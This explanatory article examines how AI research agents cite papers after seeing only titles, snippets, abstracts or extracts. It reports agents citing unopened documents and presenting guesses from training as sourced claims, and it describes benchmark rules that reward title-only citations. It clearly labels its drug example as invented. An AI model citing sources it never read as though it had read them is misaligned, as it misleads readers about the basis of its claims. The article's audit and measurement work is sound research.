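# How AI research agents infer a paper's findings from its abstract, title or search snippet

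## What does a research agent see when it cites a paper?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, opens documents and writes a cited report without a person directing each step. Google offers one called Gemini Deep Research, OpenAI and Anthropic provide search tools that let their general models work as research agents, and academic groups have released open versions. A user might ask whether a drug prevents migraine and, some minutes later, receive several pages with a link for nearly every statement.

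In scholarly writing, a citation suggests that the author has at least looked at the cited work, though human authors don't always do so. An agent can cite any document whose URL appeared in a search. It may have seen the whole paper, only the abstract, or only a few lines of text under a search result, and the citation looks the same in each case.

### Search, open, write

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's work to a loop in which it can search, fetch or stop. The model chooses each action based on the user's question and a record of what it has done and received so far.

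The model searches by writing a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short passage of text about the page. The model fetches a page by giving its address, and gets back the page's content. It can search several times in a row, fetch after every search, or never fetch. When it stops, it writes the report. Yu and colleagues express this step as r = f(q, D), where q is the question, D is the evidence gathered from searches and fetches, and r is the report.

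Many agents can also search within a document. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an agent with separate search, open and find functions. "Find" jumps to a particular passage, so the model doesn't have to scan a long document from top to bottom. OpenAI logs the same three actions for its own search tool.

Opening a paper is therefore a separate decision, and the basic loop doesn't require it before the agent cites the paper. A 600-character snippet and a 40-page paper both end up as text in the model's context (the material it can take into account at one time), and the model writes from both. It also draws on what it learned in training about drugs, trials and how papers usually turn out, which is not part of D.

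### Five levels of access

An agent's access level for a source is the most it saw of that source during the run. The five levels are title, snippet, abstract, extract and full text.

A title usually comes with a web address and perhaps a date or the authors' names. The title gives the topic, often the type of study, and only sometimes the result.

According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google builds snippets automatically, mostly from the page's own content, and favours the content that best relates to the search. The same paper can therefore produce different snippets for different queries, and an agent that searches for a drug's benefits will tend to get sentences about benefits rather than a summary of the paper. Google sometimes uses a description that the site's owner wrote instead, and owners can also shorten or block their snippets.

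Tavily, a search service built for agents, extracts up to three chunks of at most 500 characters each from a page and joins them with an ellipsis, so two sentences that were pages apart in a paper can appear side by side. Its basic setting used to return one summary per page but now returns chunks too. Developers can also have Tavily send each page's full text with the results, so an agent that only searched may have seen more than snippets. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured a median snippet of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words, in the logs of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They could not measure snippet length for Anthropic's models. A search result in Anthropic's sample output contains an address, a title, the page's age and a block of encrypted content, so outsiders can't tell how much of the page the model received.

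The abstract is the authors' own summary. An agent may get it from the paper's landing page or from an index record, a database entry with the title, authors, date and abstract but no body. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026), which introduces a research assistant that laboratories can run on their own machines, puts a typical abstract at about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a full paper at 15,000 to 35,000.

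An agent gets an extract when a second model reads the document for it. In *QUEST* (2026), an open research agent, the "visit" tool takes an address and a goal. A lightweight model receives the raw page and the goal, then returns selected evidence with a short summary. The test set-up in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) works in much the same way. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, caps the extract at 2,048 tokens per page, which would be between 6% and 14% of the text of one of Fischer and colleagues' typical papers. Search results can also be filtered this way. In *ToolSmith* (2026), a small model condenses the top ten results before the agent sees any of them.

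An extract can contain more detail than an abstract and still be a poor substitute for the paper. The agent sets the goal before it knows what the paper contains, so the extract may omit a serious problem that falls outside that goal. The agent also can't tell if the second model misread a table, because it never receives the table. Fischer and colleagues report that answer accuracy rose from 0.497 to 0.864 when they replaced their assistant's two steps, summarising a paper and then reasoning from the summary, with a single pass over the whole text.

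Full text means the body of the paper, with its methods, tables and stated limitations. A log can give the wrong impression that an agent opened the full text. The preprint server arXiv gives each paper one address for its abstract page and another for the PDF. Singha Roy and colleagues merged the two addresses when they counted which cited papers an agent had opened, so a paper counted as opened even if the agent had opened only its abstract page.

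The levels are ordered by how much of a paper an agent typically gets, but those that provide more text don't always include everything in those that provide less. A snippet may come from the results section and contain a number that the abstract omits, and an extract may leave out something that the abstract mentions.

### Why agents stop short of the full text

Sometimes the agent can't get the full paper. Many publishers show the abstract to everyone but the body only to subscribers, so fetching the paper's address returns only the abstract. Other sites block automated visitors. Yu and colleagues logged 19,574 steps taken by MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, on four sets of web research questions. Anti-bot measures stopped 1,127 of those steps, far more than dead links (42) or formats the tool couldn't read, such as video (87). Those were general web questions, and journal publishers'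 sites may well behave differently.

An agent's tools also limit what it can read. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* handles only text and PDFs and does not support pages that a browser has to build with JavaScript. As a security measure, it fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation or in earlier results, so an agent can't open a free PDF by guessing its address.

Fischer and colleagues' assistant has separate codes for a paper that it read without finding the answer, a paper that it located but couldn't parse, and a paper that it could neither find in its collection nor download. Only the first code is evidence about the paper, because in the other two cases the assistant didn't read it.

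Reading a full paper also takes many more tokens than reading its abstract. Anthropic estimates 125,000 tokens for a 500-kilobyte research PDF and lets developers set a length at which the tool truncates the text. Fischer and colleagues' figure for a paper is far lower, but it still equals the tokens in 75 to 175 abstracts. Their system screens about 100 candidates by abstract and reads 25 to 30 in full. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 retrieved about 155,000 words of documents for a typical report. OpenAI by default caps the text that its search tool returns, and limits the search context to 128,000 tokens even for models that could hold more. To save tokens, Anthropic's newer search tool has Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context.

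Developers also limit the number of steps an agent can take, so opening a paper leaves fewer steps for searching. Fischer and colleagues allow 30 tool calls per answer. The *LiveBrowseComp* set-up allows 250 steps and then forces the model to answer with what it has.

These obstacles don't fully explain why agents cite documents they haven't opened. Obstacles stopped around 6% of MiroThinker's steps, and if they are about as common for Luna, they can't be the main reason it opened only 19% of the documents it cited in one of Singha Roy and colleagues' tests. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents mostly don't try to open them. Yu and colleagues describe one version of this, "surface-level skimming", in which the agent relies on snippets and, when the answer isn't in them, rewords the query or gives up instead of opening a page. Using GPT-5 as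 the judge, they found it in 20 of 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini and 17 of 100 with MiroThinker on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Anthropic's documentation describes a default that may have a similar effect. Claude fetches a page or document when a request points to a specific one, but not when a question is open-ended and points to none, as many research questions do.

An agent's instructions also affect how much of a paper it sees. Singha Roy and colleagues told their agents to ground every factual claim in retrieved web sources and cite those sources inline. This ordinary, sensible prompt calls for many citations but doesn't require the agent to open any source, so a snippet is enough. *Dr.Credit* has a stricter rule that the agent may cite only pages it has successfully visited, not bare search results. Because the text returned by each visit is capped, the rule guarantees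 at most that the agent has seen an extract.

### One invented trial at five levels

The drug, trial and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent is researching trelozine, a pill for preventing migraine, and finds a paper titled "Trelozine for the prevention of episodic migraine in adults: a randomised, placebo-controlled trial".

The snippet reads: "…over 12 weeks, participants taking trelozine were 40% more likely than those taking placebo to halve their monthly migraine days. Trelozine was gen…"

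The abstract also includes the trial's size, 412 participants, and its main outcome, the change in monthly migraine days. Those days fell by 3.1 with trelozine and 2.3 with placebo, a difference of 0.8. The 40% in the snippet is a secondary result, 41% of participants on trelozine against 29% on placebo. The sentence that the snippet cut off ends with "generally well tolerated".

The agent's stated goal for the extract is "effect of trelozine on migraine frequency". The second model returns the main result, along with a difference of 1.3 days among participants who started with eight or more migraine days a month. It returns nothing about side effects because the goal didn't mention them.

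| | Title | Snippet | Abstract | Extract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | Absent | Favours trelozine | Favours trelozine | Favours trelozine | Favours trelozine, less clearly once dropouts count as unimproved |
| Effect size | Absent | 40% more likely to halve migraine days | 0.8 fewer days a month (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5) | 0.8 days; 1.3 in people with frequent migraine | 0.8 days; 0.5 if dropouts did not improve (interval −0.2 to 1.2) |
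| Sample | Adults with episodic migraine | Number absent | 412 adults | 412 adults | 412 adults, 58 of whom left early |
| Main outcome | Absent | Absent; shows a secondary outcome without labelling it | Change in monthly migraine days | Change in monthly migraine days | The same, with the method of measurement |
| Harms | Absent | Cut off mid-word | "Generally well tolerated" | Absent | 13% stopped because of side effects, against 4% on placebo; dizziness the most common |
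| Limitations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Uneven dropout; 12 weeks only; authors chose the frequent-migraine group after seeing the data |

From the title alone, the agent can write that researchers have run a placebo-controlled trial of trelozine for episodic migraine, but not that the drug works. Such a title makes that easy to assume.

The snippet supports a sentence like "According to a search excerpt from a 12-week trial, people on trelozine were 40% more likely than people on placebo to halve their migraine days; the excerpt does not give the number of participants." This is clumsy but true, and an agent could easily shorten it to "Trelozine reduces migraine by 40%", which would be false.

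The agent can use the abstract to write "According to the abstract, trelozine reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month more than placebo in a trial of 412 adults, and the authors describe it as generally well tolerated." Changing "generally well tolerated" to "safe" would go beyond the text.

The extract lets the agent write a more detailed sentence about benefit, which would naturally be that trelozine helps most in people with frequent migraine. The authors picked that group after seeing the results, which makes the finding much weaker, but they explain this in the methods section, which the extract doesn't include. The agent also can't write anything about harms from the extract, though it could from the abstract.

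Only the full text supports the summary a patient would want: "Trelozine reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month more than placebo, but 13% of participants stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 4% on placebo. The benefit became uncertain when the investigators assumed that people who dropped out had not improved."

### Restating, inferring and reading

The agent's finished report might contain three sentences that all link to the trelozine paper: "Trelozine reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month more than placebo," "Dizziness was the most common side effect," and "Participants on trelozine stopped treatment because of side effects about three times as often as those on placebo." All three are true of the invented trial. If the agent had only the abstract, it could have restated the first sentence from it and guessed the second from what it knows about similar drugs, but it could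 hardly have written the third without the paper's results section.

A paper's authors write its abstract and usually include the main result, so restating the abstract is often enough for a report that needs only that result. The report must claim only what the abstract supports and should ideally identify the abstract as the source. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which trains agents to delegate parts of a research task, applies this idea to search snippets. Its prompt requires the agent to add "(search snippet)" to a reference when it did not open the page, and allows such a reference only where the snippet directly states the claim. Fischer and colleagues have their system record whether it saw the full text, abstract or snippet for every citation, because they think "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work if the system saw only the abstracts of 70 of them.

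An agent is inferring when it makes a claim that isn't in any text it received. An inference can still be useful if the wording makes clear that it is one, as in "Drugs of this kind often cause dizziness; the abstract does not list side effects." It becomes a problem when the agent drops the second half and cites the paper for the first. Yu and colleagues use a broader category, "synthesis hallucination", for reports that contain content with little basis in the retrieved sources, commonly because the model has filled gaps from its training. Their GPT-5 judge found it in 25 of 100 reports from one agent framework and 80 of 100 from another. The category would include guesses about a particular paper's findings, but not all of these reports will contain such guesses.

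An agent that reads a paper can still misreport it. Fischer and colleagues require the part of their system that reads papers to quote the exact sentence supporting each answer or return "not found". In about 9% of the answers it gave, the sentence was real but the system had misinterpreted it. A person can catch this error by comparing the quotation with the answer, but when the agent has inferred the claim, there is no quotation and the person has to open the paper.

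## How can an audit tell what a cited claim rests on?

An auditor (a person or another language model) can check whether a claim about a cited paper is right by opening the paper. But to tell whether the agent had any basis for the claim, the auditor needs the agent's trace, which records its searches, the pages it opened and the text its tools returned.

Many citation checks don't use the agent's trace. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with both images and text, pairs each claim with its cited URL, fetches the page again and has a model judge whether the page supports the claim. This catches false claims and bad citations, but an agent that guessed correctly will pass. The checker may also get a different page than the agent did if the site has changed or a paywall blocked only one of them.

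Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs list queries, retrieved papers and executed code without linking each claim to its evidence. The auditor has to reconstruct those links. Running the agent again doesn't recover them, because the model may make different choices the second time.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims. "Trelozine reduced migraine and was well tolerated" contains two, and the agent may have had evidence for only one of them. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, a benchmark of 230 questions about finance, allow one value, event, attribution or causal statement per claim. They keep qualifiers such as dates and units, and leave out forecasts and opinions. The answers they audited averaged between 28 and 127 claims, depending on the system.

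2. Link each claim to its citations. Agents often put one link at the end of several sentences, so the auditor has to decide which of them it covers.

3. Normalise the addresses. A journal page, a PDF, a preprint and an index record can all be the same paper. The auditor strips tracking codes from the addresses and matches the rest by the paper's permanent identifier (its DOI), or by title and authors. It's worth noting which version the agent saw, since a preprint can differ from the published paper.

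4. Find every appearance of the source in the trace. It may turn up in search results, opened pages, extracts from a second model or files that the user supplied. An empty output field doesn't prove that a tool returned nothing. Zhou and colleagues warn their auditor that the result may sit in a later record.

5. Assign the highest access level. This depends on the text that came back, not on the name of the tool. A successful fetch may have returned only an abstract, or a cookie notice.

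6. Test the claim against the text. The auditor should use everything the agent received from that source, not just the text at the highest level. The agent's own plans and restatements don't count as evidence. A calculation does count if the numbers that went into it appear in the trace.

Counting how many cited documents an agent opened, as Singha Roy and colleagues did, takes at most the first five steps. This shows whether the agent opened a paper, but not whether what it read contained the claim.

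### Why one verdict is not enough

In the last step, the auditor determines whether a claim is grounded, meaning that text the agent received backs it up. A claim is supported if the cited document backs it up, whether or not the agent read that document, so the auditor has to open the document to check this. A claim can pass either test and fail the other.

Zhou and colleagues record two verdicts for every claim. The second is on whether any reliable source, rather than the cited one specifically, confirms the claim. Their auditor must read the body of a source before ruling on a claim and may use search snippets only as leads, which is a stricter rule than many agents follow.

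In one answer, GPT-6 Astra explained that the cost of capital includes the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand. This claim was true but ungrounded, because the trace contained no definition of the term. In another answer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. This claim was grounded, because the model had retrieved someone's reading notes containing that figure, but the book the notes summarise gives about 2.5%.

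An audit that recorded only the trace verdict and treated every ungrounded claim as an invention would raise many false alarms. Across the 18 systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims were true.

An audit that checked only whether claims were true would miss the correct guesses. Only 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's answers contained a claim that was both ungrounded and false, but 14.8% of its claims were ungrounded and true. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run with Pi (a harness, or software that runs a model and supplies its tools), 41.7% of answers contained an ungrounded false claim, and 1.5% of claims were ungrounded and true. Some of the gap in false claims comes from length, since DeepSeek's answers averaged 127 claims and Astra's 32. Of individual claims, 0.62% of DeepSeek's and 0.03% of Astra's were both ungrounded and false.

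A true but ungrounded claim isn't always a fault. Few readers would want a source for the definition of a common term. These claims were most frequent on easy questions, averaging 36% of claims at the two simplest levels and 13% to 16% at the two hardest. But it is a fault when the claim carries a citation, because the agent is then telling the reader where the information came from.

The harness also affects the result. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, true but ungrounded claims made up 12% of the total on Pi and 47% on another harness, DSH. An audit's figures therefore apply to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

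*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the documents cited for a claim from the documents that support it. A report can cite a paper that doesn't support the claim, or omit one that does. The survey also separates support from influence. A document may have led the agent to a conclusion without justifying it, so finding a paper in the trace just before a claim proves little about what the claim rests on.

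### Ten invented claims

Everything in this example is invented. It uses the trelozine trial from the previous section. The agent found the trial through a search result for the journal's page and cites that page in its report, but it read the abstract in an index record at a different address. It also saw a snippet of a follow-up study, an extract from a treatment guideline, the title of a cost study and the full text of a laboratory study. The report also cites a drug regulator's page whose address does not appear in the trace.

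| Claim | Cited source | Most the agent saw | Grounded? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trelozine reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month more than placebo | Trial | Abstract | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The trial had 412 participants | Trial | Abstract | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Dizziness was the most common side effect | Trial | Abstract | No | Yes |
| 4. Trelozine reduces migraine by 40% | Trial | Abstract | No | No |
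| 5. The benefit lasts for a year | Follow-up study | Snippet | No; the snippet covers only people who completed the year | No, for the same reason |
| 6. Doctors should try two other drugs first | Guideline | Extract | Yes | No; the guideline says one |
| 7. Trelozine is cost-effective | Cost study | Title | No | No; the study finds that it is not |
| 8. Researchers have modelled the cost-effectiveness of trelozine | Cost study | Title | Yes | Yes |
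| 9. Trelozine blocks a pain receptor in mouse nerve cells | Laboratory study | Full text | Yes | Yes |
| 10. The regulator approved trelozine in 2024 | Regulator's page | Nothing | No | Yes |

Five claims are grounded and six are supported, but only four are both. A checker that only fetched the cited pages again would pass claims 3 and 10, even though the agent wrote them from memory or guessed. A checker that only read the trace would pass claim 6, where the second model misread the guideline and the agent repeated the mistake.

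Claim 2 shows why the addresses need normalising. If the auditor failed to match the index record to the journal's page, the agent would appear to have seen only a snippet about the trial. The snippet doesn't give the number of participants, so the auditor would wrongly mark the claim as ungrounded.

An auditor also can't reach a verdict from the access level alone. The agent saw only the title of the cost study, which is enough to support claim 8 but not claim 7.

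### Scoring rules that hide the difference

A benchmark can give an agent credit for citations without checking either verdict. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, includes one that scores long, cited answers to computer science questions. The judge is a language model that receives the answer and any quotations the assistant supplied from its sources. When a reference has only a title, the judge's instructions are to count it as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant.

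A fully supported claim with a supporting quotation earns 1 point for citation recall (the share of claims that their citations support), while a claim that the judge accepts on the title alone earns 0.5. The scoring gives partial credit because some assistants can't display quotations and others can't get the text for copyright reasons. But an assistant that read the whole paper without quoting it gets the same half point as one that saw only its title.

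If the invented trelozine report included no quotations, each of its ten claims could still earn half a point, including the false one about cost. Its citation recall would then be 0.5, the same as for a report with five properly quoted claims and five unsupported ones. The test's final score is the average of citation recall, citation precision, relevance and coverage. Precision also gives half credit when there is no quotation, so a report whose references are all title-only could score 0.75 overall if it got full marks for relevance and coverage.

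Bragg and colleagues say that their citation measures don't check whether a cited paper exists or whether a quotation appears in it. They removed quotations from the output of systems that had no access to real literature, because those systems would probably have invented some and gained points for them. The title rule comes from the judge's instructions printed in the paper. The developers may have changed those instructions since, so anyone relying on a newer AstaBench score should check the current code.

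*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a similarly lenient rule for the first of its several checking levels. A claim passes if it cites a document that the agent retrieved and that is on the right topic. The instructions explicitly set aside whether the document fully proves the claim. This is a reasonable first filter and would catch claim 10 in the example, but the other nine claims would probably pass. A score from this level alone would therefore be a very poor measure of citation quality.

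### Finding where an error entered

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One reads the pages, another writes notes on them, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. The reading agent may have had a paper's full text while the orchestrator had only a sentence about it. An auditor who searches the combined trace would find the full text and could assign the claim an access level that the orchestrator never had.

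Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, test each agent against its own inputs. They start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and check whether the inputs of the agent that wrote it contained cited evidence for it. If they did, and the agent carried over the right citations, they move back to the agent that supplied the evidence. They repeat the test until they find the error or reach an original document. They take the documents from the trace instead of fetching them again, and discard citations to URLs that the system never retrieved.

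One audit method, which has been applied to three open systems, separates invented claims from three kinds of citation mistake: relying on uncited notes, leaving out the citation, and citing only some of the sources needed. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes. The agent that wrote the research notes made errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but most of its errors didn't reach the final report.

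In MS-Agent, another of the systems, 0.9% of sampled sentences in single-document summaries had errors, compared with 62.0% in AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the documents found by a query. The systems also use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with snippets taken directly from the cited pages, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were about four points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

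Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, look for the point at which an agent first relied on something it hadn't established. They collected 2,790 runs on questions with known answers, divided each run into stretches of work with a single local goal, and had experts mark the stretches that contained harmful errors. Of the runs that ended with the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one such stretch, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the research behind it was sound.

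The auditing method DRIFT lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each one in the trace, and tracks the claims that later work depends on. It grades evidence as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Evidence is weak if, for example, the crucial link rests on a snippet or the agent never checked it. DRIFT counts weak evidence as an error only if the agent goes on to treat the claim as settled, so the agent can still follow up a promising snippet as long as it doesn't rely on it too soon.

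### What a trace can leave out

Some search tools hide the content of their results, as Anthropic's does by encrypting it. An auditor can then establish that the agent saw at least the title, but not that a more detailed claim is ungrounded. An audit needs a third verdict, "cannot tell", for these cases. Zhou and colleagues' auditor uses one when it can't read part of the trace or finish searching it, but they count those claims as ungrounded in their published figures.

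This matters most for systems with incomplete traces. Seed-2.1-pro, running in an application called Trae Work, had the study's highest rate of true but ungrounded claims, at 70.9%, and less than 1% of its claims were grounded. But Zhou and colleagues had only a partial record of its activity. They caution that missing evidence doesn't show that DuMate, another system with a partial record, used no tools. The same caution applies to Seed-2.1-pro, so the 70.9% doesn't measure how often it guessed.

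Even a record that looks complete may have gaps. Zhou and colleagues list no tool calls in 56.5% of answers from Claude Opus 5.5 on the Codex harness, yet only 8.3% of its answers had no grounded claims. An answer written without tool results should have no grounded claims, so the count of calls is probably too low.

An agent may also cite a source that it has seen only as described in another document. For example, it might read a review article that describes a trial, then cite the trial instead of the review. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, found this in Alicia, a personal agent he built to work with his own notes. Alicia linked a claim about courage to a note it hadn't retrieved, on a book by Antonio Damasio. The claim came from one of Alicia's earlier summaries, and the note contained no passage about courage.

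A reviewer then traced 33 of Alicia's citations and judged that 20 had come through an intermediary in this way. The reviewer could compare 15 of those with the cited note, and found full support in two, partial support in seven and none in six. These results come from one person's agent and one reviewer's judgement, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere, but they do suggest that an audit should record which document supplied each claim as well as which one the report cites. In another response, Alicia named the summary in its text but used no bracketed links. That answer was more honest about its source, but the automated audit recorded no citations for it because it counted only bracketed links.

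Most of these audits use a language model as the judge, and its reliability varies a lot with the task. Zhou and colleagues' auditor agreed with the final expert label on 92.3% of 2,126 trace verdicts and 91.6% of 1,372 factual verdicts, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. That is accurate enough to distinguish a system with 47% true but ungrounded claims from one with 12%, but a few misjudgements could substantially change a rate as low as DeepSeek's 1.5%.

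Sorting errors by type is harder. Hirsch and colleagues' method matched the human label on 76% of the 50 sentences they checked. Finding the first error in a run is harder still. DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in Wang, Feng and colleagues' tests, but it scored only 24.1% overall and 12.0% on the more difficult runs. Newer models may do better, but an auditor who needs to know where a claim went wrong will probably still have to read the trace.

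## How often do agents cite papers they have not opened, and do their reports say so?

An agent's trace records the pages it opened, so an auditor can fairly easily measure what share of its cited documents it opened. Singha Roy and colleagues published this measurement for six systems in October 2026. Five of the six opened at most 30% of the documents they cited on any set of questions, and three of those five opened less than 4% on every set.

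### Opening rates by system

The counts cover four sets of questions. ResearcherBench has 65 questions about current AI research, and CS2-Expert has 25 computer science questions written by experts. Singha Roy and colleagues added 18 tasks from DeepResearch Bench II and 17 from ResearchRubrics, choosing ones that had no single right answer and required the agent to draw on a body of literature. They counted each cited link once per set and treated it as opened if the agent retrieved that page at any point while producing the report.

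| System | ResearcherBench | CS2-Expert | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 of 496) | 13.3% (34 of 256) | 9.3% (27 of 291) | 8.9% (17 of 190) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 of 611) | 30.0% (88 of 293) | 16.1% (68 of 422) | 28.2% (70 of 248) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) | 3.5% (19 of 536) | 1.1% (8 of 750) | 1.1% (6 of 559) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) | 2.3% (13 of 561) | 1.3% (10 of 751) | 0.2% (1 of 471) |
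| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) | 0% (0 of 445) | 0% (0 of 303) | 0% (0 of 290) |
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) | 64.9% (63 of 97) | 30.5% (36 of 118) | 29.4% (25 of 85) |
| Gemini Deep Research | No data | No data | No data | No data |

Sol is another OpenAI model from the same generation as Luna, and DR Tulu is a small open research agent.

Luna opened no cited pages in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports. Its 95 openings of cited pages were all in the other 20 reports, averaging nearly five each. Luna cited about eight links in a typical report, so it probably opened more than half of what it cited in those 20. It seems to decide for each report whether to open any pages. Sonnet 5 also opened no cited pages in 44 of its 65 reports, but it opened only one or two in each of the rest.

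This clustering makes the rates on the smaller sets less reliable. If Luna had opened five cited pages in each of two more ResearchRubrics reports, its rate there would have been 14% instead of 9%. Some of the difference between that 9% and its 19% on ResearcherBench may well be due to chance.

Opening rates also depend on how many links an agent cites. Sonnet 5 cited about 22 links per ResearcherBench report, roughly three times as many as Luna. So although Luna's opening rate was eight times Sonnet 5's, it opened only about three times as many cited pages. Two agents could open the same pages and have very different rates if one also cited every other search result.

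### What "not opened" can mean

When Luna hadn't opened a page, it had usually seen a snippet of about 90 words. Its log is fairly complete, but page openings appear there in two forms. OpenAI's search tool records some as separate actions and returns other opened pages inside the results of other calls. Singha Roy and colleagues counted both by looking for a header that marks opened content. They report that counting only the separate actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

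The results for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic encrypts its search results, which may contain far more of a page than a short snippet. Sonnet 5 fetched 1% to 4% of its cited pages in full, but it could have seen a substantial part of any number of the others. Singha Roy and colleagues acknowledge the encryption in an appendix, but in the main text they write that Sonnet 5 "engages even less" with its sources than Luna does, which their data can't establish.

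QUEST has the highest rates by far, but its visits return only extracts, so it may never have seen a cited paper's full text. The counting method also slightly favors QUEST over Claude, because a QUEST visit counted as soon as it was requested, while a Claude fetch had to succeed.

The rate for Gemini Deep Research is unknown because Google's interface returns the finished report and its links without a record of the steps in between. Its row is therefore blank, though Gemini may have opened some papers.

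Research agents also cite company blogs, documentation and news stories, so not all the links are to papers. Singha Roy and colleagues don't report separate rates for scholarly sources. An agent that opened a link to an arXiv paper may have opened only the abstract page.

All of the questions came from research benchmarks, and many were about AI or computer science, where authors often post free copies of their papers. In medicine, an agent would run into more paywalls. *Affinage* (2026), which describes a system that summarises the literature on individual genes, searched PMC, Europe PMC and Unpaywall, which provide or locate free copies, for the full texts of the papers the system cited, and could retrieve only about 46% of them. An agent limited to those services could try to open every paper it cited and still have to cite more than half of them without the full text.

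### Evidence from other systems

There appears to be no comparable count for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, or for scholarly papers alone. Studies of related behaviour suggest that it varies a lot between set-ups.

*RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates research agents with scoring rules drawn from experts' reports, covers 980 runs and 15,798 successful page reads, or about 16 per run. These figures don't measure how many of the cited pages the agents had read. An agent could open 16 pages, cite four of them, and cite another 20 that it had seen only in search results.

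*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave several agents 1,969 unsolved biomedical questions and recorded how often they responded without using any tool. DeepSeek-V4 did this 31.3% of the time, and 62% on a harder set. Some of these responses were refusals, which do no harm, but any paper an agent cites without using tools comes from memory.

In everyday chats, most citations come from a search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited did not appear in their search results. The models therefore had no search snippet for those pages, although users may have supplied some of the addresses.

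Amani and colleagues also found that, in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were not supported by any cited page but were supported by a page that the search had returned and the model hadn't cited. An opening rate covers only cited links, so it can miss documents that an answer was based on. However, the researchers compared the claims with text they had collected from the pages, so they can't tell how much of each page the model saw.

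Some scholarly systems, such as Affinage, work from abstracts by design. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire new research, GPT-4.1 had to explain why each of 238 papers would help with a research question, given only the question and the paper's title and abstract. Such a system would open few or none of the papers it cites, so measuring how often it does would add nothing to what its developers have already stated.

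### Wording that implies reading

Whether citing an unopened paper misleads readers depends partly on how the report describes the paper. If an agent saw only the abstract of the invented trelozine trial, it could accurately write "The authors tested trelozine in 412 adults and found 0.8 fewer migraine days a month than with placebo." But a reader will probably assume that the agent read the paper, because a person who had read it would write the same way. Starting the sentence with "according to the abstract" would correct that impression.

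| Wording | What it suggests the agent saw | Least access that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "Researchers have compared trelozine with placebo" | Little more than that the trial exists | Title |
| "A search excerpt from the trial gives a 40% higher chance of halving migraine days" | A snippet | Snippet |
| "According to the abstract, trelozine was generally well tolerated" | The abstract | Abstract |
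| "The authors tested 412 adults and found…" | The paper | Abstract, for the facts; the wording suggests more |
| "The authors acknowledge that dropout was uneven" | The discussion of limitations | Full text, or an extract with that passage |
| "The trial did not measure quality of life" | The whole paper | Full text |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. To say that a trial didn't measure something, the agent must have looked everywhere the measurement might appear. If it has only the abstract, it can say only that the abstract doesn't mention quality of life.

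*ReviewPilot* (2026) is a system that screens papers and extracts data for systematic reviews. Under its instructions, when the model can't get a paper's full text, it may fill in a field only if the abstract states or necessarily implies the value, and it must quote the sentence that establishes it. It must leave every other field empty rather than guess from the topic or similar studies. It can then search the web for the missing values, but only on pages about that paper, not in later papers that cite it, reviews, news stories or blogs. For each value it finds, it must give the page's address and an exact quotation.

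These rules control what the system records, but they don't by themselves ensure that a report written from those records mentions the abstract. A reader who sees "412 participants" in a finished review would still need a label to know which text the number came from.

A citation alone doesn't show whether an agent opened the paper. The *SearchSwarm* prompt defines a citation as an assertion that the source "explicitly states or directly entails this specific claim", and treats an invalid citation as worse than none. If the model can't back a claim with text it retrieved, it must drop the claim or point out the gap. But a model can satisfy even this strict rule with a sentence copied from a search snippet, without reading the source.

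Affinage reads only abstracts, and its developers disclose this for the system as a whole. They call it the system's largest limitation and explain that Affinage can't report details found only in a paper's methods, results or supplement. Their accuracy check counts any claim that goes beyond the abstracts as unsupported. A single notice is enough here because the system reads every paper in the same way. If an agent opened three papers and relied on snippets for another 20, readers couldn't tell from a general notice which papers it had opened.

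### Do agents admit what they skipped?

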